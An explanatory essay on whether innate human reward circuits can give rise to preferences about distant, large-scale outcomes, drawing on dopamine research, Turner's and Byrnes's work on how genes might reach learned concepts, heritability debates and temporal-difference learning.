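# Can Innate Human Reward Systems Express Preferences over Large-Scale Outcomes?

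## What reward systems are and what the question asks

The innate human reward system is a set of brain circuits, largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that determine which events count as good or bad for learning. They respond to things like sweet food, warmth, relief from pain and the company of other people. Some people also say they care about the climate in 300 years or the fate of distant galaxies. It is not obvious how a mind that learns from things like sugar and pain comes to have preferences about such distant outcomes, or whether those preferences are really about the outcomes themselves.

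Philosophers argued over this gap long before anyone recorded from a neuron. David Hume took the sceptical side in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue*, a section of the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He denied that human minds contain any such passion as "the love of mankind, merely as such", independent of a person's qualities, services or relation to ourselves. He granted that any creature's misery can move us when it is near and we picture it vividly. But he attributed this to sympathy, which extends to animals and so, he thought, is no evidence of a special affection for humankind. He compared the supposed love of mankind with sexual love, which strengthens other affections, so that a lover values beauty or wit more than anyone else would. If we loved all humans as humans, he argued, a good quality in a stranger should win more affection than an equally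 bad one earns hatred, but he thought experience showed the contrary.

The philosopher William MacAskill seems to be a counterexample. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that when people live matters no more to their moral worth than where they live. In NPR's *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now* (2022), he compared humanity's lifespan with that of a typical mammal species, which lasts a million years, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for 300,000. A writer for The Conversation calculated that a population of only one billion, lasting as long as the average mammal species, would mean 9.1 trillion future people, and admitted that such numbers are hard to feel.

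The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Hume was asking why people repay loans. He thought the public interest "too remote and too sublime" to move most people in such dealings, and concluded that the motive for acting justly comes from education and human conventions. So even if Hume was right that we are born with no love of mankind, MacAskill could have learned it.

### Primary reward and prediction error

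A primary reward is a signal that the innate reward system produces without prior learning, though experimenters often use the term for the sugar or juice itself. Sweetness is the usual example. According to *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026), rodents, human infants and other primates share many facial reactions to sweet and bitter tastes. The signal depends on taste rather than nourishment. *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Anselme and Robinson, 2015) cites evidence that animals drink more saccharin solution than water, although saccharin has no nutritional value.

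Some inborn rewards are not bodily pleasures. Schultz (2015), in *Reward*, describes a parent who gets up for a crying baby for the fifth time, at five in the morning. This meets none of the parent's bodily needs and is no fun, yet the reward of caring for offspring seems to be innate. Schultz also points out that the body has no receptors for reward as such, so the brain has to construct its reward signals from ordinary sensory input.

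Most of what people work for has learned value, the worth that a situation, idea or plan acquires through experience or reasoning. The classic evidence on how a neutral thing acquires worth comes from monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a reward such as fruit juice. Early in training, most of these neurons fired a short burst just after the reward arrived. After several days, they fired the burst when the light came on and did not respond to the reward, which was now fully expected. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due.

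The neurons' firing matched a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the animal predicted. Firing rises when the reward is better than predicted, stays level when it is as predicted and falls when it is worse. The error then corrects the next prediction, by a rule that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had put into equations in the 1980s. An effect called blocking is one sign that learning depends on surprise. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because it already expects the food.

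In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the central finding about these errors one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also expect researchers to overhaul or abandon the classical model. Many dopamine neurons do not show the pattern (in the 1997 paper, 55 to 80 per cent responded to rewards in this way), and some experiments find that dopamine supports learning where there is no reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a 2026 study in mice, found that the animals learn more from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards. Fitting more trials into an hour therefore does not teach them more, which contradicts the usual trial-by-trial models.

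The dispute matters less here because all sides accept that a light with no innate value can come to affect an animal much as juice does. If dopamine also carries prediction errors about things other than reward, as several of the rival theories hold, then the same system helps build the animal's picture of the world as well as its valuations. That would make it a more promising basis for concern about distant things.

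### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, agreed, and Scientific American's *Dopamine* describes the experiments that changed his mind. His colleague Terry Robinson had been destroying the dopamine neurons of rats to model Parkinson's disease. The rats stopped seeking food, and the researchers had to feed them artificially. Berridge expected that sweet food would no longer please them, but they still licked their lips at it, as normal rats do, and grimaced at bitter food. When the team raised dopamine levels with electrodes, the rats ate far more voraciously but looked no more pleased, and sometimes less.

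Berridge and Robinson therefore split reward into "wanting", the pull that makes an animal approach a thing and work for it, and "liking", the pleasure of having it. The retrospective *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* gives a further reason for the split. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, but nobody thinks addicts come to enjoy each dose more and get by on less, as they should if dopamine were pleasure.

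Anselme and Robinson collect other cases in which wanting occurs without liking, or liking without wanting. Mice with a genetic dopamine deficiency can starve while surrounded by appetising food, but still prefer sugar to water once they are made to eat. In another experiment, recovering cocaine addicts could press buttons for injections of either salt water or a very low dose of cocaine. They chose the cocaine more often, though they noticed no difference in how they felt and believed they had tried both equally.

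"Wanting" can also change without new learning. Rats learned to avoid a lever that signaled a mouthful of very salty liquid. Two days later, the experimenters injected them with substances that mimic the brain signals of salt deficiency, and the rats immediately approached the lever, though they had never tasted the liquid in that state.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, does not accept the split between wanting and liking. He holds that genes specify rewards as goals, and that a single specification produces both the work to obtain the goal and the emotion on getting it. He calls this a great economy in evolution. This seems to explain fairly well why wanting and liking usually occur together, but it explains less well why a rat that enjoys sugar will not cross the cage to get it. Anselme and Robinson acknowledge that theirs is one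 of several interpretations of dopamine.

The split between wanting and liking matters for someone like MacAskill. Liking depends on receiving the thing, and nobody alive today will experience the world a million years from now. Anyone who acts for that world must therefore be moved by wanting or by some pleasure available now, such as the pleasure of thinking about that future.

### Why fitness is not a human goal

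Natural selection favours genes according to how many copies of them reach later generations, including copies in relatives. Biologists call this quantity inclusive fitness. Selection did not produce animals that simply want inclusive fitness, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, explained why in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He argues that a creature that pursued only fitness is possible in principle. It would need no separate hunger drive, because it would eat knowing that starving creatures leave no offspring. It would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its fitness, and it would see no point in sex with contraception.

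Natural selection could not build a reward system around an explicit goal of fitness, because the animals it acted on had no concept of fitness. For example, an animal that eats sweet fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No animal before humans could foresee that sequence, and humans have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. But selection could make the sweet taste rewarding, since the animal experiences it within moments of eating and it correlated with having more descendants in ancestral conditions. The animal then only has to work out how to get more fruit. When hominid brains later became able to reason about distant consequences, they used the ability to obtain the existing rewards. Selection works by small changes, and rebuilding the whole system around fitness would have been a far larger one.

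People enjoy chocolate, saccharin and sex with contraception because reward systems respond to sweetness and sex rather than to the propagation of genes itself. Schultz similarly distinguishes the ultimate function of reward, which is to propagate genes, from its everyday functions of learning, approach, choice and emotion.

This argument is theoretical, and it explains why fitness is absent from human goals better than it explains the particular rewards humans ended up with. But it is hard to dispute that a circuit can only reward what it can register at the time. Fitness is itself a remote outcome, and selection would have favored an innate reward for it more strongly than for any other remote outcome. If selection did not produce that reward, an innate reward for the welfare of people in the year 1,000,000 would be surprising.

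Creatures with these rewards are not necessarily indifferent to the far future. Yudkowsky ends by asking what our descendants should do with a billion galaxies, and finds the idea of filling them with maximally efficient replicators unappealing. Humans learn from rewards such as sugar, but this judgement is about galaxies, and it is hard to say what kind of judgement it is.

### Preferences about outcomes

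Some preferences rank actions rather than outcomes. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, defines preferences as states that rank an organism's available actions, given what it detects about the world and itself. Dehydration, for example, moves drinking up an animal's ranking. He argues that such preferences could have evolved before anything like belief, and his evidence is a kind of computer program that learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded in which situations. The program does not represent what its actions lead to, so it does not prefer one action to another for the sake of an outcome.

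An outcome preference is a ranking of states of the world rather than of one's own experiences. To have one, a mind needs a world-model, which is a learned representation of how things are and what an action would lead to.

Wanting to feel that the forest is safe is different from wanting the forest to be safe. The two desires usually lead to the same behaviour, because good news about the forest is usually true. But suppose loggers have cleared the forest, and two people, one with each desire, receive a forged report that it is thriving. The first person has what she wanted, but the second person's desire is unmet, and she would say so if she knew the truth. Even before the report arrives, the second person has a reason to pay for an independent inspection, whereas the first has some reason to avoid seeing the results.

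The distinction between wanting and liking is separate from the distinction between a feeling and the forest's safety. A brain can "want" a feeling, and it may also be able to "want" the forest's safety if the idea of a safe forest can acquire learned value.

A large-scale outcome is a state of affairs that is vast in number, space or time and that the person who prefers it may never perceive. The scale of a preference is separate from whether it concerns the world or a feeling. A mother who wants her son to be safe at school, whether or not she ever hears about his day, has a preference about the world, but on a small scale. If a man wants to go to bed feeling that humanity has a future, his preference is about how he feels that night, even though the feeling concerns something large.

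An optimiser, by contrast, selects actions by how well their expected results score on some objective. The standard imaginary example, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised, is the paperclip maximiser, whose only objective is the number of paperclips in existence. Its description includes no pleasure, sympathy or taste for paperclips. A million paperclips on a planet it will never observe count for a million times as much as one on a desk in front of it. Yudkowsky's imagined pursuer of fitness has the same structure with a different objective.

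Whether innate human reward systems can express preferences over large-scale outcomes then comes down to four questions:

1. Can a large-scale outcome be an input to the inborn circuits, in the way that sweetness is?
2. If it cannot, can preferences that people learn under the influence of those circuits still refer to such an outcome, and not merely to a feeling about it? Hume's account of justice suggests that a "no" to the first question leaves this one open.
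3. Does the strength of these preferences follow how much is at stake? Psychologists call a weak response to the amount at stake scope insensitivity, and a person who cares equally about a thousand lives and a billion may not be ranking the outcomes that she names.
4. Do the answers carry over to other optimisers, including ones that have no inborn rewards of the human kind?

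## What inborn circuits can and cannot detect

The innate reward system receives signals about sweetness from the tongue, through nerves that run to much the same places in every human. Whether it could also respond to a famine on another continent or the climate in 300 years depends on what inputs the inborn circuits receive and what genes can specify before the brain learns anything.

### Learning and steering

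Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two interacting parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds the world-model, makes plans and predicts their outcomes. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reflexes and produces the signals that train the learning subsystem, so it corresponds closely to the innate reward system. Describing the theory in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone compares the learning subsystem at birth to an artificial neural network with random connection strengths. It produces little of use at first, but it can learn to drive, speak or do almost anything else.

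Byrnes's claim that this part of the brain learns "from scratch" is about fine detail. He accepts that genes set the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which biases each area towards certain kinds of pattern, but each brain still has to learn the patterns.

The steering subsystem also has its own sensory systems. One is the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the midbrain that quickly detects motion, faces and threats. According to Marblestone, it lets the steering subsystem react before the cortex has finished processing a scene, or even before the cortex has learned what a face looks like.

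The most concrete evidence for the division comes from counts of cell types in mice. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured which genes were active in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brain. They kept sorting the cells into smaller groups as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the groups, and ended with 4,998 groups, 97 per cent of them neurons. They then located many of these types in slices of a mouse brain and counted how many were needed to account for 95 per cent of the mapped positions in each structure. The midbrain had the highest count, followed by the hypothalamus, then the pons and medulla in the brainstem.

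Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result in an independent atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*. They sorted cells into 5,322 groups, and the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most. The pallium, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, had only an intermediate number, even though it is 4 to 15 times larger than the other major structures and the team sampled far more cells from it.

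Chen and Macosko (2026) use Byrnes's division to explain the pattern in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review article not yet peer-reviewed. They argue that learning regions grow by copying the same modules, while steering regions grow by adding new kinds of cell. If the number of cell types rises as N^k, where N is the number of neurons, k is below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions, so doubling the neurons in a steering region more than doubles its cell types. A general-purpose learner needs no special cells for faces or music, because what a patch of cortex represents depends mostly on its inputs. But the circuit for swallowing has to time dozens of head muscles while accounting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach, and it would be no use for anything else.

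Chen and Macosko worked on the first atlas, and they thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems, so their review uses his theory to interpret the counts and doesn't test it independently. Other interpretations are possible. Yao and colleagues found that the many groups in the deep regions resemble one another more closely than the fewer groups in the pallium do, and that a single cortical area often contains more types than a single cluster of cells in the hypothalamus. They suspect that the deep regions contain many dedicated survival circuits that have changed little during evolution, while cell types in the upper regions diversified faster. This is nearly the opposite of Chen and Macosko's account, in which selection keeps adding types to the steering regions.

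It is also unclear how well the mouse pattern holds in primates. *Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification* reports more diverse neurons in part of the human temporal lobe than in two areas of mouse cortex, which suggests that the human cortex did not expand only by adding more of the same kinds of neurons. By contrast, *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* cites a human atlas in which an unusually varied class of neurons was most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* describes great variety in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but the study sampled only small parts of both.

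These counts are good evidence that genes specify many distinct circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They are much weaker evidence about what those circuits detect, and they do not show that the cortex learns from scratch. A separate argument for learning from scratch is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, while one estimate puts the storage capacity of the adult cortex and cerebellum at around 10^15 bits. But a small set of genetic rules can specify many connections, and an inborn fear of death might need only a few of them, so the genome's size does not rule out such a fear.

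Stimulation experiments provide more evidence about function. Chen and Macosko cite studies of rodents in which stimulating particular groups of cells drove thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation. They also cite case reports of human patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. They infer that the steering subsystem includes more than "base" drives, and they count compassion and curiosity among the inborn drives.

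However, an electrode bypasses the normal input, so these studies show what the circuits can produce but not what normally triggers them. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The shame he would feel comes largely from his steering subsystem, which has no representation of a scientist or of admiration, so something has to connect the learned idea to the inborn reaction.

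### Turner's argument from inaccessible concepts

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that genes cannot specify this connection directly. He begins with a programmer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The obvious method is to write a rule that counts the trees in the AI's world-model and gives a higher score for a higher count, but the programmer has to write it before training, when the AI has no concept of a tree. Training will put the concept somewhere in the network, in a form nobody can predict, so the programmer cannot say where the rule should look.

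If the cortex learns from scratch, the same obstacle applies to genes. A child learns at some point that people die, and the child's brain stores the concept, probably in several places. For genes to wire up a fear of death directly, the concept would have to be stored in the same neurons of everyone's temporal lobe, say neurons 89642 and 976387 (Byrnes's made-up serial numbers), and the genes would have to connect those neurons to the hypothalamus. Byrnes thinks most people may well store the concept in the same small region, but not in the same neurons. Some cultures may even have two concepts of death where others have one.

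Sensory inputs are different because their locations are predictable. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in nearly everyone, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. Turner accepts that such circuits are possible, but he denies that genes can specify a circuit that fires if and only if a person is thinking about death. He says the same about thoughts of one's family, cheating on a partner, seeking power and someone else's higher status. Genes still influence all of these thoughts indirectly, much as a programmer influences a trained network by choosing the training method and the data.

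Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. The problem of reaching learned concepts is soluble for AI developers too, and evolution solved it.
2. Evolution solved it in a way that AI developers cannot copy.
3. Genes cannot directly reach the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner argues for the third. The options overlap somewhat, since genes might access a handful of concepts but not the rest. One commenter who preferred the second option also expected genes to hard-code only a few things, and Turner replied that this sounded more like the third.

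An inborn circuit might be able to detect a learned concept if the concept formed in a predictable place in the brain. Every sighted person learns to detect edges in the same area at the back of the brain, and shapes perhaps in a neighbouring one, so the concept of a person might reliably form at a certain distance from both. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept would miss it in a blind person, who would then lack whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. But blind people care about others as much as anyone does, so either the circuit is not an important cause of that concern or it does not exist.

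This is a good argument against a circuit that checks one location, but not against a detector that finds the concept in some other way, as Turner admits. He also infers from the general reorganisation of blind people's brains that they store the concept of a person in a different place, but he cites no measurement of this.

His confidence has changed. He first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had found a workaround. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s dispute over why chicks peck. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This seems a weak reason to lower the estimate, because even if a behaviour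 that looks inborn has a developmental history, genes may guide that history.

In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a technique for training artificial networks in which the developer controls which part of the network learns from which data. If something similar happens in the brain, genes could influence roughly where a concept forms, and an inborn circuit could be wired to that area. Turner says it is unclear whether genes can or do use anything like this. But his argument depends on concepts forming in unpredictable places, and he now thinks there is a fair chance that this is wrong for some concepts.

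### Outcomes with no sensory signature

An inborn detector could respond to the face, cry or thin body of a starving child in the same room, or to a photograph of the child. But people learn of a distant famine from a headline, a radio bulletin or a table of figures, in any of thousands of languages. These reports share a meaning but no shape or sound that a detector could pick out, and extracting the meaning requires a learned world-model.

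Inborn circuits cannot detect the climate in 300 years, because no light or sound from it reaches anyone alive now. A person who worries about it may have seen film of a flood or heard alarm in a speaker's voice, and inborn circuits could react to both. But the film and the voice are in the present, and they would look and sound the same if the climate forecast were wrong.

It is therefore much harder for genes to specify a circuit that detects large-scale outcomes than one that detects death or family. Death has local signs such as blood, stillness and the smell of a corpse, and animals that responded to those signs left more descendants. If genes do turn out to specify a circuit that detects the concept of death, this long history of selection on plentiful examples would be a large part of the explanation. There is no such history for the fate of galaxies. Someone could accept Turner's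 30 per cent, or a much higher figure, for a few ordinary concepts and still think it very unlikely that any inborn circuit detects a large-scale outcome.

Some of Turner's critics propose other routes by which genes might reach learned concepts, and these could in principle extend to large-scale outcomes.

### Goals set through the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, thinks Turner looks for the connection in the wrong place. Organisms with no nervous system still find food, avoid danger and reproduce, so evolution had produced elaborate control systems long before the cortex. He argues that when the cortex evolved, genes linked it to these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, so they did not have to attach goals to raw sensory input or find concepts in a new world-model.

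On this account, genes fix the desired value of a bodily variable, and the animal learns the rest. In the simplest case, the older machinery determines what counts as hunger, genes set the target at "not hungry", and the cortex learns which things bring the body back to that target. The animal therefore comes to care about food. Thoughts also affect the body. When someone recognises a lion, the older systems release chemicals that change the body, and the person feels the change. Merely thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off some of the same reaction. Kulveit believes that genes can point fairly easily to things like sex and love for one's family in this way.

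Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but he asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. He also did not see how signals from the body would help with love for family, since family members are usually close enough to see and hear anyway. Kulveit was unsure whether his mechanism counts as direct or indirect access.

Kulveit's reply establishes that the inborn circuits receive input from more than the eyes, ears and tongue, and that a thought can trigger them. It gives much weaker support for inborn preferences over large-scale outcomes. Eating ends hunger, so the body can correct a wrong idea about what is food. But how the climate turns out in 300 years changes nothing in the body of anyone alive today. The thought of a ruined climate can make someone's heart race, but only after learning has linked that thought to something the body already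 reacts to. Even then, the variable the genes set is the state of the body, not the climate.

### Crude detectors that train better ones

A commenter on Turner's essay argued that evolution has solved the problem many times, through what he called proxy matching. Genes specify a crude detector that responds to roughly the right thing during an early period of life. The detector's signal trains a circuit in the learning part of the brain. That circuit becomes far more accurate than the detector and eventually takes over from it.

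His example is imprinting. A newly hatched chick has an inborn detector for something like a large moving object that stays nearby, which is nearly always a parent. The chick follows it and learns what it looks like. Once it has learned this, the chick follows only its own parents, or a very good imitation of them. Before then the detector is easy to fool, and young birds have imprinted on humans and even on a glider. The commenter treats such errors as evidence for the theory, because a crude detector should fail this way when the early environment is abnormal. He offers similar accounts of jealousy, anger and empathy, and suggests that people sometimes get angry at inanimate objects because the detector for a wrongdoer is crude.

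Marblestone describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that shows how far a chain of such steps can go. The model starts with an innate cue for one object causing another to move. The object causing the motion is usually a hand, so the cue can teach the system to recognise hands. If the system also has an innate face detector that draws attention to the eyes, and an assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, it can learn to tell where someone is looking. Gaze direction is fairly abstract, but the model needs only two simple detectors to learn it.

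Turner replied that imprinting does not solve his problem, because the chick's parent, a large moving object in front of its eyes, was never inaccessible. He could not think of a proxy that would reliably pick out a concept like "someone is cheating me". He seems to be right about imprinting, but the gaze model shows that an inborn detector can make it possible to detect some things it does not itself respond to. It is unclear how far this applies to human social concepts. Inborn social rewards that might depend on it, such as a reward for another person's happiness, need separate treatment.

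Another commenter proposed that genes could define a concept by examples. The genes might encode something like a few rough images of trees, and once the brain had developed, some process could look for the neurons that respond most strongly to them. For death, the examples might be what follows severe illness or what resembles dreamless sleep. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on these ideas, answered that notions of death vary widely between cultures, and that children often need adults to explain that a dead person has not simply gone away.

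Both proposals require examples that the senses can register. The parent has to be near the chick while the crude detector is operating, and a tree has to look roughly like the stored images. No child can observe the year 1,000,000, and the ancestral environment contained no scene that genes could have encoded as an example of it. These mechanisms could help a child acquire a concern for people in general, which the child's world-model might later apply to people far away or not yet born. But that last step comes from learning, and the inborn detector would still respond to faces and voices.

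### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that the approach treats the mind as too blank at birth. His main evidence is heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences. He cites a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and religiosity, moral intuitions, vegetarianism and foreign policy preferences are also heritable. Heritability often rises with age, and for intelligence it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller would expect heritability to fall with age if genes supplied only a few crude rewards and everything else came from experience.

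He also thinks Turner's argument would prove too much. Genes can build an adult spine or heart without access to an adult one, so he sees no reason they would need access to an adult brain to build a fear of death. He cites the jumping spider, which has extra eyes that detect predators approaching from behind. In his view, those eyes encode a fear of death in the spider's anatomy.

The comparison with organs does not fully answer Turner's point. An embryo grows a heart without experiencing the outside world, but a child has to learn the concept of death, and where the brain stores it is not settled until then. As another commenter noted, babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a fear of dying in the abstract. The spider's eyes show how selection can prevent death without giving an animal any idea of death. They respond to movement behind the spider, which is the kind of input that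 Turner agrees genes can use.

Heritability is a more serious matter, but Turner and his allies do not deny it. Pope roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. Byrnes suggested how genes could influence political values without an inborn detector for political ideas. Suppose Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian arguments appeal to her, but she never hears any during her sheltered childhood. She becomes authoritarian only as an adult, when she meets more people, reads more, and eventually finds the ideas that suit her. On this account, heritability rises with age because people take time to find views that fit their temperaments. Byrnes admits he does not know what kind of innate reward would favour authoritarianism, so his explanation is incomplete.

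Miller's own research may offer the best reason not to infer an inborn detector from heritability. In 2012 he and his colleagues published a study of the heritability of talking and texting on smartphones. Nobody supposes that genes specify a circuit for recognising smartphones. People presumably differ genetically in sociability or restlessness, and those differences affect how they use whatever devices they have. Miller's list also includes voter turnout, although there were no elections for most of human evolution. Concern for the distant future could likewise be quite heritable even if no inborn circuit responds to the distant future. Most of these studies also compare people within a single culture, so they provide little evidence about how far that culture determines what its members care about.

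Miller's evidence rules out the view that innate rewards are the same in everyone and that only upbringing makes people's values differ. It also makes it likely that some people are born more disposed than others to take up a cause like MacAskill's. But it does not settle whether genes can act on a particular concept. One commenter suggested testing this by looking for a gene whose only noticeable effect is on how people think about one thing, such as seeking power. A gene that changed only how much its carriers cared about the year 2300 would be strong evidence against Turner. Miller's own summary of the genetics makes such a gene seem unlikely, because thousands of variants usually contribute to each trait, and each variant affects many traits.

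## How the idea of a distant outcome acquires value

If no inborn circuit responds to the climate in 300 years, anyone who cares about it must have learned to. The simplest candidate explanation is the process that Schultz and colleagues saw in monkeys, in which a light that came before juice took on much of the juice's value. A piece of news can acquire value from a reward in the same way, but this process alone can't give value to an outcome that nobody has experienced.

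### The temporal-difference rule

Sutton and Barto's rule compares two successive predictions. Let V(now) be the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from the present situation, V(next) the estimate for the situation that comes after it, and r any reward that arrives in between. The prediction error is

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The learner then changes V(now) by α times the error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The number γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

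Suppose a girl hears about famine relief on the radio, which leads her to picture a child who now has enough to eat, and picturing the child gives her a reward of 1, perhaps through an inborn response to other people's happiness. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let the values of hearing the news and picturing the child both start at 0. In the first episode, hearing the news brings no reward and leads to a situation with a value of 0, so its value stays at 0. Picturing the child brings a reward of 1 where she predicted 0, so its value rises by half the error, to 0.5.

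In the second episode, hearing the news leads to a situation worth 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the value of hearing the news rises to 0.25. The error for picturing the child is now 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value of picturing the child rises to 0.75.

| Episode | Value of hearing the news | Value of picturing the child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

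Both values approach 1. The news has acquired value even though it never coincided with a reward, and a jingle that regularly came before the news could then acquire value from it.

Learned value can also disappear. Suppose that after the third episode, picturing the child stops producing any reward. In the fourth episode, the value of hearing the news still rises to 0.6875, because picturing the child was worth 0.875 when the girl heard it. But the value of picturing falls to 0.4375, and from the fifth episode the value of hearing falls too. With enough repetitions, both return to 0. A concern that depended on this rule alone would need an occasional reward to last.

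The rule's bigger limitation is that it updates values only for situations the learner has been through. In its basic form, it stores a separate number for each situation, and a situation that has never occurred keeps its initial number. The girl has heard the news and pictured the child many times, but she has never been in the year 2300. She will also never receive a reward from that year, so there is no reward at the far end of the chain from which value could spread back.

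### Valuing an outcome nobody has experienced

A mind with a world-model can value things before they happen. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, divides what a planner needs into beliefs about what leads to what (the transition function) and a number for how desirable each outcome is (the reward function). In his example, someone believes that opening the fridge has a 0.9 probability of leading to a chocolate bar, and she values the bar at 10. Opening the fridge is then worth 9 (0.9 × 10), even if she has never opened that fridge.

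The same calculation works for outcomes that no one has seen, provided the planner can assign them a value. Suppose the girl, now an adult, has to vote on a sea wall. She believes that a certain city has a 70 per cent chance of being habitable in 2300 with the wall and a 30 per cent chance without it. Her world-model represents the habitable city as containing things whose value she has already learned, such as families with homes and children with enough to eat. If she values the homes at 6 and the food at 4, a habitable city is worth 10 to her, and the wall is worth 0.4 × 10, or 4, more than no wall. This difference can affect her vote today even if she receives nothing in 2300.

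Adding up the parts is a simplification. Most people would not value a city at 10 if its well-fed families lived under a brutal dictator, even though it had the same homes and food. The total also leaves out anything about the year 2300 that her world-model doesn't include. But people do have views about outcomes with no precedent, and they seem to need some method of this kind to form them.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay by Byrnes, proposes how the brain might assign value to a plan. When someone considers a plan, several brain areas predict how the body would respond to it, such as by tensing up, salivating, laughing or cringing. Each area learns its predictions from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem then combine perhaps dozens of these predictions into one judgement of how desirable the plan is, and they can change the weights according to the state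 of the body. A plan expected to lead to a large meal is judged more desirable when the person is hungry and less desirable when she is full. This would explain why the salt-deprived rats approached the salty lever at once.

The proposal also suggests an answer to Turner's argument that genes cannot locate learned concepts. The predictors learn which thoughts come before tears or a racing heart, so the inborn circuit only has to read the predictors and does not need to find the concept of famine in the world-model. On this account, the thought of a flooded city in 2300 gets its value from the bodily reactions it predicts in a person alive now. However, this is a theory of how the brain works, not an experimental finding, and Byrnes says he is still confused about parts of it, including whether the brain favours simple sensory cues over abstract ideas when learning what predicts reward.

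### Which idea gets the credit

When a reward comes as a surprise, a person usually has several things in mind, and the brain has to change the value of some of them and not others. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Byrnes explains his view of it by imagining a demon who can edit the desires of an agent who starts life with none. The demon sees the reward signal and how strongly the agent desired what is happening. If the agent's desire for a situation was 10 points and the situation brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers that desire.

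The demon knows nothing about the world or what the desires mean. It follows crude rules, such as changing the value of whatever the agent is thinking about when the surprise occurs. So if the girl is thinking about the fed child when the reward arrives, she comes to want the child to be fed. When she later makes plans, she looks for ways to feed children rather than ways to get more reward, even though reward shaped her desire.

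Some credit could still go to the reward itself, or to the pleasant feeling that comes with it, and a person could come to want that (AI researchers call this wireheading). Byrnes gives two reasons why this desire need not take over. First, if credit goes mainly to thoughts that slightly precede the surprise, the reward comes too late to receive much. Second, ideas learned earlier have an advantage. A child discovers that eating sweets predicts a reward, and only years later discovers that certain signals in her brain predict it equally well. By then she already predicts the reward accurately, so there is no prediction error left and the new idea gains no value, through the same blocking effect. He expects nearly everyone to want to feel good to some degree, while also wanting other things.

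Blocking can affect what a person comes to want from charity. Suppose the girl is thinking about both the fed child and her own kindness when the first reward of 1 arrives, and her brain corrects the value of each idea by half the prediction error. Each gains 0.5, together they predict the whole reward, and learning stops. She now wants the child to be fed and wants to be kind. If the idea of the fed child had already predicted the full reward, the idea of her kindness would have gained no value. Two people with identical inborn rewards might therefore end up with different desires, one for an end to famine and the other for a generous character, because they happened to be thinking about different things early on.

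Byrnes also expects such crude editing to produce conflicting desires. A man may like a plan when he thinks of it as protecting his grandchildren's climate and recoil from it when he thinks of it as never flying again, even though he knows it is the same plan. This seems realistic, and it makes it harder to say how much he values the climate.

The essay's best support for the view that people want things other than reward comes from the author's own desires. He would not mind if his taste changed from chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. Someone who wanted only reward would have no reason to object, as long as whatever replaced the children was equally rewarding. This evidence is introspective, though few parents would disagree with it.

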